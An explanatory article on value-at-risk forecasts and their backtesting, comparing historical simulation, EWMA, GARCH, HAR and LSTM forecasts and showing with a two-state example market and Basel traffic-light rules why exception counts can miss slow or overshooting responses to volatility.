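# Exception rates and quantile scores for judging value-at-risk forecasts, and why backtests can miss a slow or excessive response to volatility

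## Value-at-risk forecasts and how they follow volatility

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio of financial assets should exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1% or 5%. If a bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, its one-day 1% VaR is $10 million. Investment banks built the first VaR models for their trading portfolios. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, proposed letting banks use VaR to calculate the capital they must hold against market losses, as Gurrola-Perez and Murphy recount in *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors* (2015). Brokers and clearing houses also use VaR to set the collateral that traders must post.

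A backtest checks value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts against the losses that followed, mainly using two statistics. The exception rate is the share of days on which the loss was larger than the forecast. The mean quantile score also reflects how far apart the loss and the forecast were. The two statistics can rank the same forecasts differently, largely because forecasts differ in how they follow changes in volatility, the typical size of price moves.

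### A quantile that nobody observes

Let $L_t$ be the portfolio's loss on day $t$ in percent of its value, positive when the portfolio loses money and negative when it gains. Let $V_t$ be the forecast for that day, also positive for a loss, and let $\alpha$ be the target probability of a larger loss (1% unless another level is stated). The true VaR is the $V_t$ that satisfies

$$P(L_t > V_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) = \alpha,$$

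where $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ is everything known at the end of the day before. That conditioning makes VaR a conditional quantile: it belongs to one particular day, given the state of the market on its eve. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, use the same definition and add that a forecaster may work with less than the full information.

Papers differ in the sign they give VaR. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, define it as a quantile in the lower tail of returns, so it is negative. Ormaniec, Pitera and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating value at risk*, multiply that quantile by −1, which gives the positive $V$ above.

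If returns are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the true 1% VaR is $2.326\,\sigma$, because a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326 with probability 1%. A portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1% has a VaR of 2.33%, and one with a daily standard deviation of 3% has a VaR of 6.98%.

The standard deviation of returns changes over time. Large price moves tend to follow large ones, and small moves tend to follow small ones, a pattern called volatility clustering. Recent returns therefore carry information about tomorrow's risk, and the true VaR changes from day to day.

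Nobody can observe the true VaR, though, because each day has its own distribution of possible losses and only one loss from it occurs. A loss of 0.4 against a forecast of 2.3 is unremarkable whether the true VaR was 2.3 or 7. A single exception is also weak evidence against a forecast, since even a perfect forecast at the 1% level has about 2.5 exceptions in a 250-day trading year. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, concluded that the quality of a VaR method can be measured only indirectly with real data, so he used artificial returns, for which he knew the true VaR because he had generated them himself.

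### Historical simulation

Historical simulation (HS) reads the forecast directly off past losses. Sort the last $n$ daily losses from largest to smallest, $L_{(1)} \ge L_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge L_{(n)}$, and take

$$V = L_{(\lfloor n\alpha \rfloor + 1)},$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. With $n = 250$ and $\alpha = 1\%$ this is the third-largest loss of the past year. For a real trading book the losses are those that today's portfolio would have made on each past day. Taylor and Wang list 100, 250 and 500 days as the common window lengths.

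Historical simulation needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which partly explains its popularity with banks. But as Pritsker points out, giving each of the 250 days a weight of 1/250 treats them all as draws from one unchanging distribution. Löfdahl Grelsson (2026), in *On the modeling assumptions of Historical Simulation for Value-at-Risk*, makes the same point with a formula. If volatility varies, each past return should be multiplied by the ratio of today's volatility to the volatility on the day it occurred. Plain historical simulation is the case in which that ratio is always 1.

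This forecast depends on only a few days with large losses. After a calm year with a standard deviation of 1%, the three largest losses would typically be around 2.8, 2.5 and 2.3, and the forecast is the third largest, so $V = 2.3$. If the portfolio now loses 5, the top three become 5, 2.8 and 2.5, and $V$ rises only to 2.5. For the same reason, a 250-day forecast barely changed after the stock market crash of October 1987. If the portfolio gains 5, $V$ does not change. Pritsker proved that the forecast cannot rise unless the latest loss exceeded it. A forecast that is correct today will therefore stay the same or fall tomorrow with probability 99%.

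The forecast takes even longer to fall. A large loss keeps its full weight until it leaves the window 250 trading days later, so the forecast may drop on a day when nothing of interest happened. $V$ can also never exceed the worst loss in the window. A shorter window makes the forecast respond faster, but Gurrola-Perez and Murphy note that the tail of a distribution is harder to estimate from fewer observations. In the lecture text *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the lag after a volatility spike is as long as the window.

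### Forecasts built from a variance

The remaining classical estimators first estimate tomorrow's standard deviation and then multiply it by a constant. The simplest is the rolling normal estimator. With $\bar r$ the average return over the last $n$ days and $s$ their sample standard deviation,

$$V = 2.326\,s - \bar r .$$

Every return in the window affects this forecast, and gains count as much as losses because $s$ depends on squared deviations. Ormaniec and colleagues use a version that corrects for having to estimate $s$. It replaces 2.326 with $\sqrt{(n+1)/n}$ times the corresponding quantile of a Student-t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For 250 days the multiplier becomes 2.346, which is less than 1% higher. The correction is larger for shorter windows.

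A rolling-window variance estimate has the same weakness as historical simulation, because it weights all observations equally. *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* (2026) notes that each observation in a rolling window counts the same until it leaves the sample. If the standard deviation jumps from 1 to 3, the variance jumps from 1 to 9, and an estimate from a 250-day window takes 125 days to rise halfway to the new variance.

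An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) lets old returns fade instead. Write $v_t$ for the variance forecast for day $t$ and $r_t$ for the return on that day. Then

$$v_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,r_t^2 + \lambda\,v_t, \qquad V_{t+1} = 2.326\sqrt{v_{t+1}} .$$

The decay factor $\lambda$ sets how quickly the forecast responds to a change in volatility. At the widely used value of 0.94, the latest squared return has a weight of 6% and the one before it 5.6%, and the forecast closes half of any gap between its variance and the actual variance in about 11 days. At 0.97, that takes 23 days. The recursion needs a starting value, which *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* takes from the first 75 squared returns of each window.

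GARCH(1,1), short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, adds a constant:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \omega + a\,r_t^2 + b\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

EWMA is the special case with $\omega = 0$, $a = 1-\lambda$ and $b = \lambda$. When $a + b < 1$, the constant $\omega$ pulls the variance back towards a long-run level of $\omega/(1-a-b)$, so a GARCH model predicts that unusually high volatility will fade. The coefficient $a$ determines how much the variance jumps after a surprise return, and $b$ determines how long the jump lasts.

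In a GARCH model, if today's variance is at its long-run level, tomorrow's variance equals today's plus $a(r_t^2 - \sigma_t^2)$. The forecast therefore rises whenever the return, up or down, is larger than one standard deviation, which happens on about 32% of days if returns are normal. In a market that follows such a process, the true VaR should rise on roughly one day in three, while historical simulation raises its forecast on about one day in a hundred.

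The user estimates $a$ and $b$ from past returns, typically again each day, so the speed at which a GARCH forecast responds to volatility is also an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. Pritsker fitted the model to ten exchange rates against the dollar and found values of $a$ from about 0.05 for the yen to 0.20 for the lira. Ormaniec and colleagues obtained $a = 0.17$ and $b = 0.8$ from US stock index returns of 2016 to 2021, with a 95% confidence interval for $a$ of 0.00 to 0.48. Across that interval, the weight of the latest squared return in the variance forecast ranges from zero to nearly one half.

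To get from the standard deviation to a VaR, one must still decide on the distribution of the noise, that is, of returns divided by their standard deviation. With normal noise the multiplier is 2.326, give or take the small correction above. With Student-t noise, which produces extreme returns more often, the formula is

$$V_{t+1} = \sigma_{t+1}\,\sqrt{\frac{\nu-2}{\nu}}\;\bigl|t_\nu^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr|,$$

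where $t_\nu^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and the square root rescales it to a variance of one. For $\nu = 5$ the multiplier at the 1% level is 2.61, about 12% above the normal one. At the 5% level it is 1.56 against 1.645, so there the heavier-tailed noise gives the lower VaR. The choice of noise shifts the level of the forecast. It has little to do with its timing, except through the fitted values of $a$ and $b$.

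The forecasts respond to volatility at quite different speeds. In the table below, every forecast starts from a long calm spell at a standard deviation of 1%. The first two columns of figures give the forecast after one isolated return of 5% in an otherwise calm market. The last two give it after the standard deviation has jumped to 3% and stayed there. Those last two columns use average values (9 for each squared return), so they show typical levels, and actual paths would scatter around them. GARCH has $a = 0.17$, $b = 0.8$, normal noise and a long-run standard deviation of 1%, and its coefficients stay fixed.

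| Forecast | After one loss of 5% | After one gain of 5% | After 10 days at 3% | After 25 days at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, 250 days | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Rolling normal, 250 days | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| EWMA, $\lambda = 0.94$ | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| GARCH(1,1) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| True VaR | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The two equally weighted methods are still far from the correct level after a month. Pritsker likewise found in simulations that the equally weighted variance method was about as good as historical simulation, and that exponential weighting was clearly better than either. GARCH nearly gets there in ten days but then stays at 6.5, because the constant in its formula keeps pulling it towards the calm level.

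### Intraday data and a neural network

A daily return is a crude measure of a day's volatility. A portfolio that falls 3% by noon and recovers by the close has a return of zero, and every method so far would treat that day as quiet. The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Corsi (2009) proposed in *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*, starts instead from realised volatility, $RV$, the square root of the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day. It forecasts tomorrow's value with an ordinary regression on the latest day, the average of the last 5 days and the average of the last 22:

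$$RV_{t+1} = c + \beta_d\,RV_t + \beta_w\,RV_t^{(5)} + \beta_m\,RV_t^{(22)} .$$

Corsi estimated the three coefficients at 0.372, 0.343 and 0.224 for S&P 500 futures from 1990 to 2007. The latest day appears in all three terms, so its total weight is about 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the latest squared return in the EWMA. If volatility jumps from 1 to 3, the forecast with these coefficients is 1.9 after one day and 2.9 after a month. If returns are normal, multiplying by 2.326 gives VaR forecasts of 4.4 and 6.7. Dimitriadis and Puke also assume normality to get VaR from their HAR model, which they fit to the variance.

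Ormaniec and colleagues forecast VaR without a volatility formula. They use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps an internal state, with adjustable gates that control how much of the old state to retain. The input is the last 250 returns, or the last 50 for a 5% VaR. They add the window's average and several polynomial transformations of each return, because without these the network recovered even the variance poorly. The network is tiny by current standards, with five neurons in its recurrent layer and 16 in the next, and its single output is $V$.

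Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the mean quantile score on past data. This score is the average over days of $(\mathbf{1}\{L_t > V_t\} - \alpha)(L_t - V_t)$, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 on days with an exception and 0 otherwise. Any return in the window can in principle move the forecast, by an amount that no one specified in advance. The forecast responds to volatility at whatever speed lowered the score during training, so the network's behavior is hard to predict in conditions unlike those it was trained on. On market data, the network's forecast rose faster than GARCH's, and in the pandemic crash of 2020 it went much higher.

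### Conservatism, reaction speed and overshoot

Three words describe how a forecast can depart from the true VaR.

Conservatism means setting $V$ higher than the true VaR. In a calm market with a true VaR of 2.33, a forecaster who always states 3 is conservative. Losses exceed 3 on about one day in 740 instead of one in 100, and the bank holds 29% more capital than the 1% target requires. Supervisors may not mind the extra capital, but it costs the bank money.

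Reaction speed is the number of days a forecast needs to approach the true VaR after volatility has changed, and it can differ between rises and falls in volatility. With $\lambda = 0.94$, the EWMA forecast is 10% below the true VaR 25 days after the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3. Twenty-five days after the standard deviation falls back to 1, the forecast is still 3.8, which is 64% too high. The EWMA closes the same share of the variance gap in both cases, but the remaining gap is much larger relative to a true variance of 1 than to one of 9.

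Overshoot is a temporary rise in the forecast above the true VaR after a shock, whereas a conservative forecast is persistently too high. In the GARCH row of the table, one return of 5% in a market that stays calm lifts the forecast to 5.2 while the true VaR remains 2.3, and ten days later the forecast is still about 2.8. On real data, identifying overshoot takes judgement, because a return of 5% may well mean that risk has risen, and then 5.2 could be right or even too low.

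Ormaniec and colleagues use "overshoot" in two nearly opposite senses. They give "overshoots" as another name for exceptions, which are losses above the forecast. Later they write that their network "overshoots" in the pandemic, meaning that its forecast went too high, which makes exceptions rarer.

### A market with two states

In an invented market, the true VaR is known exactly, so forecasts can be compared with it. Returns are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1 on the 90% of days that are calm and 3 on the 10% that are turbulent. The true 1% VaR is then 2.326 on a calm day and 6.979 on a turbulent one.

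Four forecasters work in this market. The ideal forecaster knows each morning which kind of day it is, as no real forecaster can, and states 2.326 times the current standard deviation. The constant forecaster ignores the state and gives the same number every day, the VaR of a day picked at random. That number solves

$$0.9\,P(Z > V) + 0.1\,P(Z > V/3) = 0.01,$$

with $Z$ a standard normal variable, and comes to $V = 3.85$. It is also roughly where a 250-day historical simulation would settle if 25 of its days had been turbulent. The doubling forecaster agrees with the ideal one on calm days and states twice the ideal value on turbulent days, an extreme case of overshoot. The halving forecaster also agrees on calm days but states half the ideal value on turbulent ones, like a method that has covered only part of the distance.

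| Forecaster | $V$ on calm days (90%) | $V$ on turbulent days (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.33 | 6.98 |
| Constant | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Doubling | 2.33 | 13.96 |
| Halving | 2.33 | 3.49 |

The shares of calm and turbulent days are enough to calculate each forecaster's exception rate and mean quantile score. The order of the days matters only for whether exceptions cluster, and it is realistic to assume that turbulent days come in spells.

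## What the exception rate measures

Over $T$ forecast days, the exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by $T$:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{x}{T},\qquad x=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{L_t>V_t\}.$$

Six exceptions in 500 days give a rate of 1.2%, which a backtester compares with the target $\alpha$. To interpret the gap, one has to know how far the rate can stray from the target by luck. For a correct forecast that is easy to work out. By definition, a loss exceeds the true VaR with probability $\alpha$ whatever happened before, earlier exceptions included, so the exceptions are independent of one another. The count therefore follows a binomial distribution:

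$$P(x=k)=\binom{T}{k}\,\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{T-k}.$$

Over 250 days, an ideal forecaster of 1% value-at-risk has an average of 2.5 exceptions, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The probability of any given number of exceptions does not depend on the shape of the return distribution or the path of volatility. So in the two-state market, the ideal forecaster is as likely to have four exceptions in a turbulent year as in a calm one.

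A wrong forecast can also have exceptions on 1% of days, for instance if they all come in one bad month. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, therefore separates two requirements: exceptions should occur with the right frequency, called unconditional coverage, and be independent from one day to the next. The exception rate measures only frequency, so testing independence requires the dates of the exceptions.

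### Kupiec's test

Paul Kupiec proposed the best-known test of the count in 1995. It compares how probable the observed exceptions are if their true probability equals the observed rate $\hat\alpha$ with how probable they are if it equals the target:

$$LR = 2\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\hat\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{T-x}\left(\frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{x}\right].$$

The statistic $LR$ is zero when the observed rate equals the target and grows as the observed rate moves above or below it. If the forecast is correct and $T$ is large, $LR$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 with probability 5%. A backtester using a 5% significance level therefore rejects the forecast when $LR$ is above 3.84.

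With 250 days and $\alpha = 1\%$, six exceptions give $\hat\alpha = 2.4\%$ and

$$LR = 2\left[244\ln\frac{0.976}{0.99}+6\ln 2.4\right] = 2\,(-3.475+5.253) = 3.56,$$

which is not enough to reject. Seven exceptions give 5.50, which is. One exception gives only 1.18. With no exceptions, the second factor in the formula becomes $0^0$, which Campbell treats as undefined. Its limit is 1, and the statistic is then $-500\ln 0.99 = 5.03$. So counts from 1 to 6 pass and a count of 0 or 7 fails, although the target is only 2.5.

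The test's actual error rate is 9.5%, not 5%. A correct forecast has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, and the test rejects it in both cases. The chi-squared approximation needs many exceptions, but a correct forecast usually has only two or three a year. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting*, attribute the instability of standard backtests to this shortage and pool exceptions across many assets. With simple pooling, a forecast that is too high for one asset can cancel one that is too low for another, so they average over many overlapping groups of assets and test the largest deviation.

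The test can also miss bad forecasts. A bank whose true exception rate is 3%, three times the target, has a 37.5% chance of passing because it has fewer than seven exceptions in 250 days. Campbell cites Kupiec's estimates that the chance of catching such a bank is 65% after one year and roughly 90% after two. Meanwhile the bank holds too little capital. The 3% VaR is about 20% below the 1% VaR if returns are normal, and 27% below if they follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

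There is one more complication. The binomial argument assumes that a correct model comes with correct parameters, but the forecaster has to estimate them. In *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk* (2007), Escanciano and Olmo worked out what this does to the count. If the forecaster estimates the parameters once from $R$ observations and then makes $P$ forecasts, the variance of the scaled count rises from $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ to

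$$\alpha(1-\alpha)+\frac{P}{R}\,A V A',$$

where $V$ is here the variance of the parameter estimate (scaled by $R$), not the forecast, and $A$ measures how strongly the exception probability reacts to the parameters. Take normal returns with a known mean of zero, a standard deviation estimated from 250 days, and 250 forecasts. The extra term is then about 0.0019, compared with 0.0099 for the binomial part. The standard error grows by 9%, and a two-sided test based on the normal approximation rejects a correct model 7.3% of the time instead of 5%. Re-estimating the parameters regularly changes the correction, which in some cases can vanish or even reverse.

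### The Basel traffic light

Bank supervisors use the number of exceptions directly. The Basel Committee set out its approach in January 1996, in the *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*. It now sorts banks into a green, an amber and a red zone by their exceptions over the past 250 trading days. The zone determines a multiplier that scales the capital a bank must hold under its own model. The table takes the multipliers from the *Internal models approach*, the current text of the standard, and the probabilities from its companion, the *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. It also includes Kupiec's statistic.

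| Exceptions in 250 days | Probability if true rate is 1% | Probability if true rate is 2% | Kupiec's $LR$ | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% | 5.03 | Green | 1.50 |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% | 1.18 | Green | 1.50 |
| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% | 0.11 | Green | 1.50 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% | 0.09 | Green | 1.50 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% | 0.77 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 1.96 | Amber | 1.70 |
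| 6 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 3.56 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 5.50 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 7.73 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 10.23 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 12.96 or more | Red | 2.00 |

Counting exceptions can flag a correct model or pass an inaccurate one. A correct model has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years, so about one in nine banks with correct models is outside the green zone at any given time. A model with a true exception rate of 2% has four or fewer exceptions in 43.9% of years and incurs no penalty. At a true rate of 3%, a model still avoids a penalty in 12.8% of years. The Basel Committee acknowledges that no single threshold keeps both errors small, and gives this as its reason for having an amber zone.

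The traffic light and Kupiec's test can disagree. Five or six exceptions raise a bank's capital requirement under the traffic light but pass Kupiec's test. Zero exceptions fail Kupiec's test but leave the bank in the green zone, even if its forecast is ten times too high, because the traffic light is designed to detect only too little capital.

The multipliers roughly correct a forecast that is too low by a constant percentage, provided that returns are normal and the observed exception rate is the true one. Five exceptions in 250 days correspond to a rate of 2%, and for normal returns the 1% VaR is 1.13 times the 2% VaR. The multiplier rises by the same factor, from 1.50 to 1.70. For six to ten exceptions, the multiplier divided by 1.50 is also within about 1% of the corresponding normal ratio, and at ten exceptions both are 1.33. With heavier tails, the correction is too small. For a Student-t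 distribution with five degrees of freedom, the 1% VaR is 1.22 times the 2% VaR.

The standard also defines an exception. Banks compare VaR with two measures of profit and loss. The hypothetical measure revalues yesterday's closing positions at today's prices, while the actual measure includes the day's trading but leaves out fees and commissions. Banks count exceptions separately for each measure and report the larger number. A day with a missing VaR or profit figure also counts as an exception. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier and may ban the model.

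Individual trading desks face looser limits. A desk must switch to the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators, if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 1% level or more than 30 at the 2.5% level in 12 months. A correct model would average 2.5 exceptions at the 1% level and 6.25 at the 2.5% level. By the Basel Committee's probabilities, a desk with a true exception rate of 5% stays within the limit of 12 in about 52% of years. The Committee requires desks to calibrate this VaR to the last 12 months of data with equal weights, the weighting that makes historical simulation slow to respond to changes in volatility. Its guidance rules out scaling returns by volatility where that would shorten the observation period.

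### Exceptions at banks in 2025 and 2026

Countries adopt the Basel standard at their own pace. US regulators were still at the proposal stage in March 2026, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Capital recalibration*. US banks therefore still calculate capital from VaR itself, with a multiplier of 3 to 4. According to Campbell, the multiplier applies to the average 10-day VaR of the previous 60 trading days.

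The trade publication Risk.net tracks the exceptions that these banks disclose. Its commentary *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports at most seven exceptions per quarter from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021, then 10 to 30 per quarter until early 2023. There were 15 exceptions among 34 banks in the last quarter of 2024, and 34 exceptions in the second quarter of 2025, when new US tariffs unsettled markets. *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* reports that this was the highest total since early 2020, when there were 207 exceptions, which regulators largely disregarded because of the pandemic.

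If all 34 banks had correct forecasts, they would have about 21 exceptions in total in an ordinary quarter. The alarming total of 34 exceptions is about 60% higher than that. The quiet stretch of 2020 and 2021 is odder, with at most 42 exceptions in six quarters when correct forecasts would have produced nearly 130. Banks hold similar positions, so their exceptions tend to coincide and the total varies more than a binomial count would. But a shortfall lasting six quarters suggests that most forecasts were far too high. The losses of March 2020 were probably part of the reason, since a forecast with a 250-day window would have included them until the spring of 2021.

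A few exceptions can change a bank's capital requirement. JP Morgan had two in the second quarter of 2025, its fifth and sixth in nine months. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reported that the bank's multiplier rose to 3.5, an automatic result of the exception count. This added $4.1 billion to its market risk-weighted assets, the base for its capital requirement, according to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs*. Barclays left the green zone in the same quarter, after four exceptions that Risk.net linked to the tariffs. It ended 2025 with five exceptions, as *November VAR breach keeps Barclays in amber zone* records, and would have been in the green zone with four.

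*Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4* reports that Goldman Sachs had one exception in the last quarter of 2025, when only two other US banks had any. Goldman had three more in the first quarter of 2026, which with two from the spring of 2025 made six in four quarters, and its multiplier rose above 3 for the first time in more than a decade, according to *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of exceptions at US banks more than doubled, according to *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* (Buttle, 2026).

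### A weak signal of conservatism

Too few exceptions point to a conservative forecast, but at the 1% level it takes many years to be sure.

The standard error of the exception rate for a correct forecast with target rate $\alpha$ over $T$ days is $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/T}$. At a 1% target, it is 0.63 percentage points over 250 days and 0.44 over 500. Two forecasts with exception rates of 0.8% and 1.2% over 500 days have had four and six exceptions. A correct forecast has four or fewer with probability 44% and six or more with probability 38%, so neither result is good evidence against a forecast, and the difference between the rates is too small to rank the two. A true rate of 1.2% is two standard errors from the target only with about 9,900 days of data, or 40 years.

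The exception rate reacts strongly to the level of the forecast. If returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising $V$ by 10%, from 2.33 to 2.56, cuts the true exception rate from 1% to 0.52%, and lowering it by 10% raises the rate to 1.8%. But the observed rate is noisy. If a forecast is 10% too high every day, its true rate is only about one standard error below the target over 500 days, and the gap takes nearly seven years of data to reach two standard errors. Kupiec's test rejects this forecast in 27% of years, always because there were no exceptions.

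Gross conservatism is easier to detect. The forecaster who states 3 when the true VaR is 2.33 has no exceptions in 71% of years, compared with 8% for a correct forecaster. One year without exceptions suggests conservatism, and two in a row would be strong evidence of it, since a correct forecaster has only a 0.7% chance of that.

Raising the target exception rate reduces the standard error relative to the target. Over 500 days, the standard error is about a fifth of a 5% target, compared with 44% of a 1% target. However, the backtest then concerns a different quantile, and a forecast can be right at 5% and wrong at 1% if its assumed distribution has the wrong tails.

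### What the count discards

Each day contributes a single yes or no to the exception rate, which throws away most of what happened.

The exception rate ignores the size of the loss. With a forecast of 2.33, a loss of 2.4 and a loss of 10 each count as one exception. Global Trading reported that in the second quarter of 2025, Morgan Stanley lost $87 million on its only exception day and Goldman Sachs lost $153 million on one of its two. Each of those losses counted as one exception. For capital, the loss matters relative to the forecast. JP Morgan's losses that quarter exceeded its VaR by as much as 50%, but an excess of 1% would have led to the same multiplier.

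The exception rate also ignores when exceptions occur. Four exceptions on successive days leave a bank in the green zone, while five spread evenly over the year move it to amber. Campbell argues that the streak may be more worrying, because it suggests that the forecast is not responding to the market and a bank may find it harder to recover from several large losses in a row.

On the other 99% of days, all that enters the count is that the loss was below the forecast. How far below makes no difference. Take the doubling forecaster, who states 13.96 instead of 6.98 on the two-state market's turbulent days. Exceptions on turbulent days practically cease, and the overall rate is

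$$0.9\times 1\% + 0.1\times 0\% = 0.9\%.$$

The forecast produces 2.25 exceptions a year instead of 2.5. A backtester would need about 38,000 days of data, or 150 years, for this rate to be two standard errors from 1%, even though the forecast is wrong by a factor of two on every turbulent day. Overshoots of this kind will rarely show up in an exception rate.

### Padding the forecast on calm days

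Because the count adds up all days alike, a bank can make up for exceptions on some days by avoiding them on others. In the two-state market, let $p_c$ and $p_t$ be the probabilities of an exception on a calm and on a turbulent day. The exception rate is on target whenever

$$0.9\,p_c + 0.1\,p_t = 1\%.$$

The ideal forecaster has an exception rate of 1% on both calm and turbulent days, but many other pairs of rates also give 1% overall. Suppose a forecaster states only 60% of the true VaR on turbulent days, 4.19 instead of 6.98. Losses then exceed the forecast on 8.1% of turbulent days. Stating 2.87 instead of 2.33 on calm days brings the overall rate back to exactly 1%.

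The halving forecaster states 3.49 on turbulent days, and exceptions occur on 12.2% of those days. They alone contribute 1.22 percentage points to a total exception rate of 2.1%, so no forecast for calm days, however high, can bring the rate down to 1%. But the traffic light does not require a rate of 1%. In a year with 25 turbulent days, this forecaster has a 38% probability of ending up in the green zone. Raising the calm-day forecast to 3 lowers the exception rate to 1.35% and raises that probability to 76%. The average forecast is then 3.05, which is more than the ideal forecaster's 2.79, but the turbulent-day forecast is still half of what it should be.

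A bank can also do this by choosing when to overstate its value-at-risk. Suppose it has had four exceptions and the oldest will drop out of the 250-day window in 50 days. With a correct forecast in a calm market, it has a 39% chance of a fifth exception before then. If it reports a value-at-risk of 3 instead of 2.33 over those 50 days, the chance falls to 6.5%.

Where capital requirements depend on VaR, as they do in the United States, overstating VaR raises the capital a bank must hold. Reporting a VaR of 3 instead of 2.33 raises the requirement by 29% for as long as the bank does it, whereas a fifth exception raises the Basel multiplier by 13%. A bank that only wanted to minimize capital would often do better to accept the amber zone. A bank with nine exceptions has more reason to overstate, because one more would put it in the red zone, where the supervisor can stop it from using the model.

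## How a slow forecast can have the right exception rate

A forecaster who cannot tell calm days from turbulent ones sets value-at-risk too high on calm days and too low on turbulent ones, but can still have an exception rate of exactly 1% because the errors offset each other. A bank that does this deliberately has to know which days are which.

In the two-state market, the constant forecaster states 3.85 every day. On calm days the standard deviation is 1, and a loss exceeds 3.85 with probability 0.006%, or about one calm day in 17,000. On turbulent days 3.85 is only 1.28 standard deviations, and the probability is 9.95%. Weighting the two by their shares of days gives

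$$0.9\times 0.006\% + 0.1\times 9.95\% = 1.00\%.$$

For the doubling forecaster, practically the whole 0.9% comes from the calm days, as the table of all four forecasters shows.

| Forecaster | Exception rate, calm days | Exception rate, turbulent days | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Constant | 0.006% | 9.95% | 1.0% |
| Doubling | 1% | 0.0002% | 0.9% |
| Halving | 1% | 12.2% | 2.1% |

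The constant forecaster's exception rate is as close to 1% as the ideal forecaster's, and closer than the doubling forecaster's. Yet the doubling forecaster is exactly right on 90% of days, while the constant forecast is 65% too high on calm days and 45% too low on turbulent ones. A bank that based its capital on the constant forecast would hold 38% more on average than with the ideal forecast (3.85 against 2.79) and would still hold too little on turbulent days.

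The constant forecast has the right exception probability only for a day picked at random. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) notes more generally that a quantile of the long-run distribution can be valid over a long horizon even though its exceptions cluster in crises.

### How historical simulation climbs

Historical simulation comes close to reporting the same number every day, because one new loss can move its forecast up by at most one place in the ranking of past losses, from the third-largest loss to what used to be the second-largest. The forecast rises by the same amount whether the new loss was 5% or 30%.

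Take again the calm year whose three largest losses were 2.8, 2.5 and 2.3, and let the standard deviation then jump from 1 to 3. Only after three losses above 2.8 can the forecast rise past 2.8. In general, the forecast cannot reach a level $v$ until the window contains three losses at least that large, and in the turbulent state this takes on average

$$\frac{3}{P(Z > v/3)}\ \text{days},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. That is 17 days for a level of 2.8, 33 days for 4 and 63 days for 5. For the true VaR of 6.98 it is 300 days, which is longer than the window.

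If the turbulence lasts 25 days, historical simulation has about four exceptions while its forecast climbs to near 3.9. The forecast then stays there for most of the following year. Losses in a calm market almost never exceed 3.9, so the 250 days that begin with the turbulence contain about four exceptions in total. Four exceptions leave a bank in the green zone of the Basel traffic light, even though all of them came within five weeks.

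### The increases that historical simulation misses

For an investor holding the S&P 500, the 1% forecast barely moved after the crash of 19 October 1987. The crash became the largest loss, so the forecast moved only from the third-largest earlier loss to the second-largest, and Pritsker found that these were almost the same size. Losses exceeded the 5% forecast, which depends on the thirteenth-largest loss, on 7 of the 21 trading days that October. A correct forecast would have had about one exception.

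Giving recent losses more weight solves only part of the problem. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw proposed this in 1998, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each day back. With a factor of 0.99, the latest return has a weight of just over 1%, enough for a record loss to become the 1% forecast by itself. The day after the crash, this method's forecast for the investor in the S&P 500 rose to the size of the crash. For an investor who had sold the index short, the crash was a huge gain, so the forecast did not move until the market's partial recovery caused losses over the next two days, even though this investor was just as exposed to the much higher volatility.

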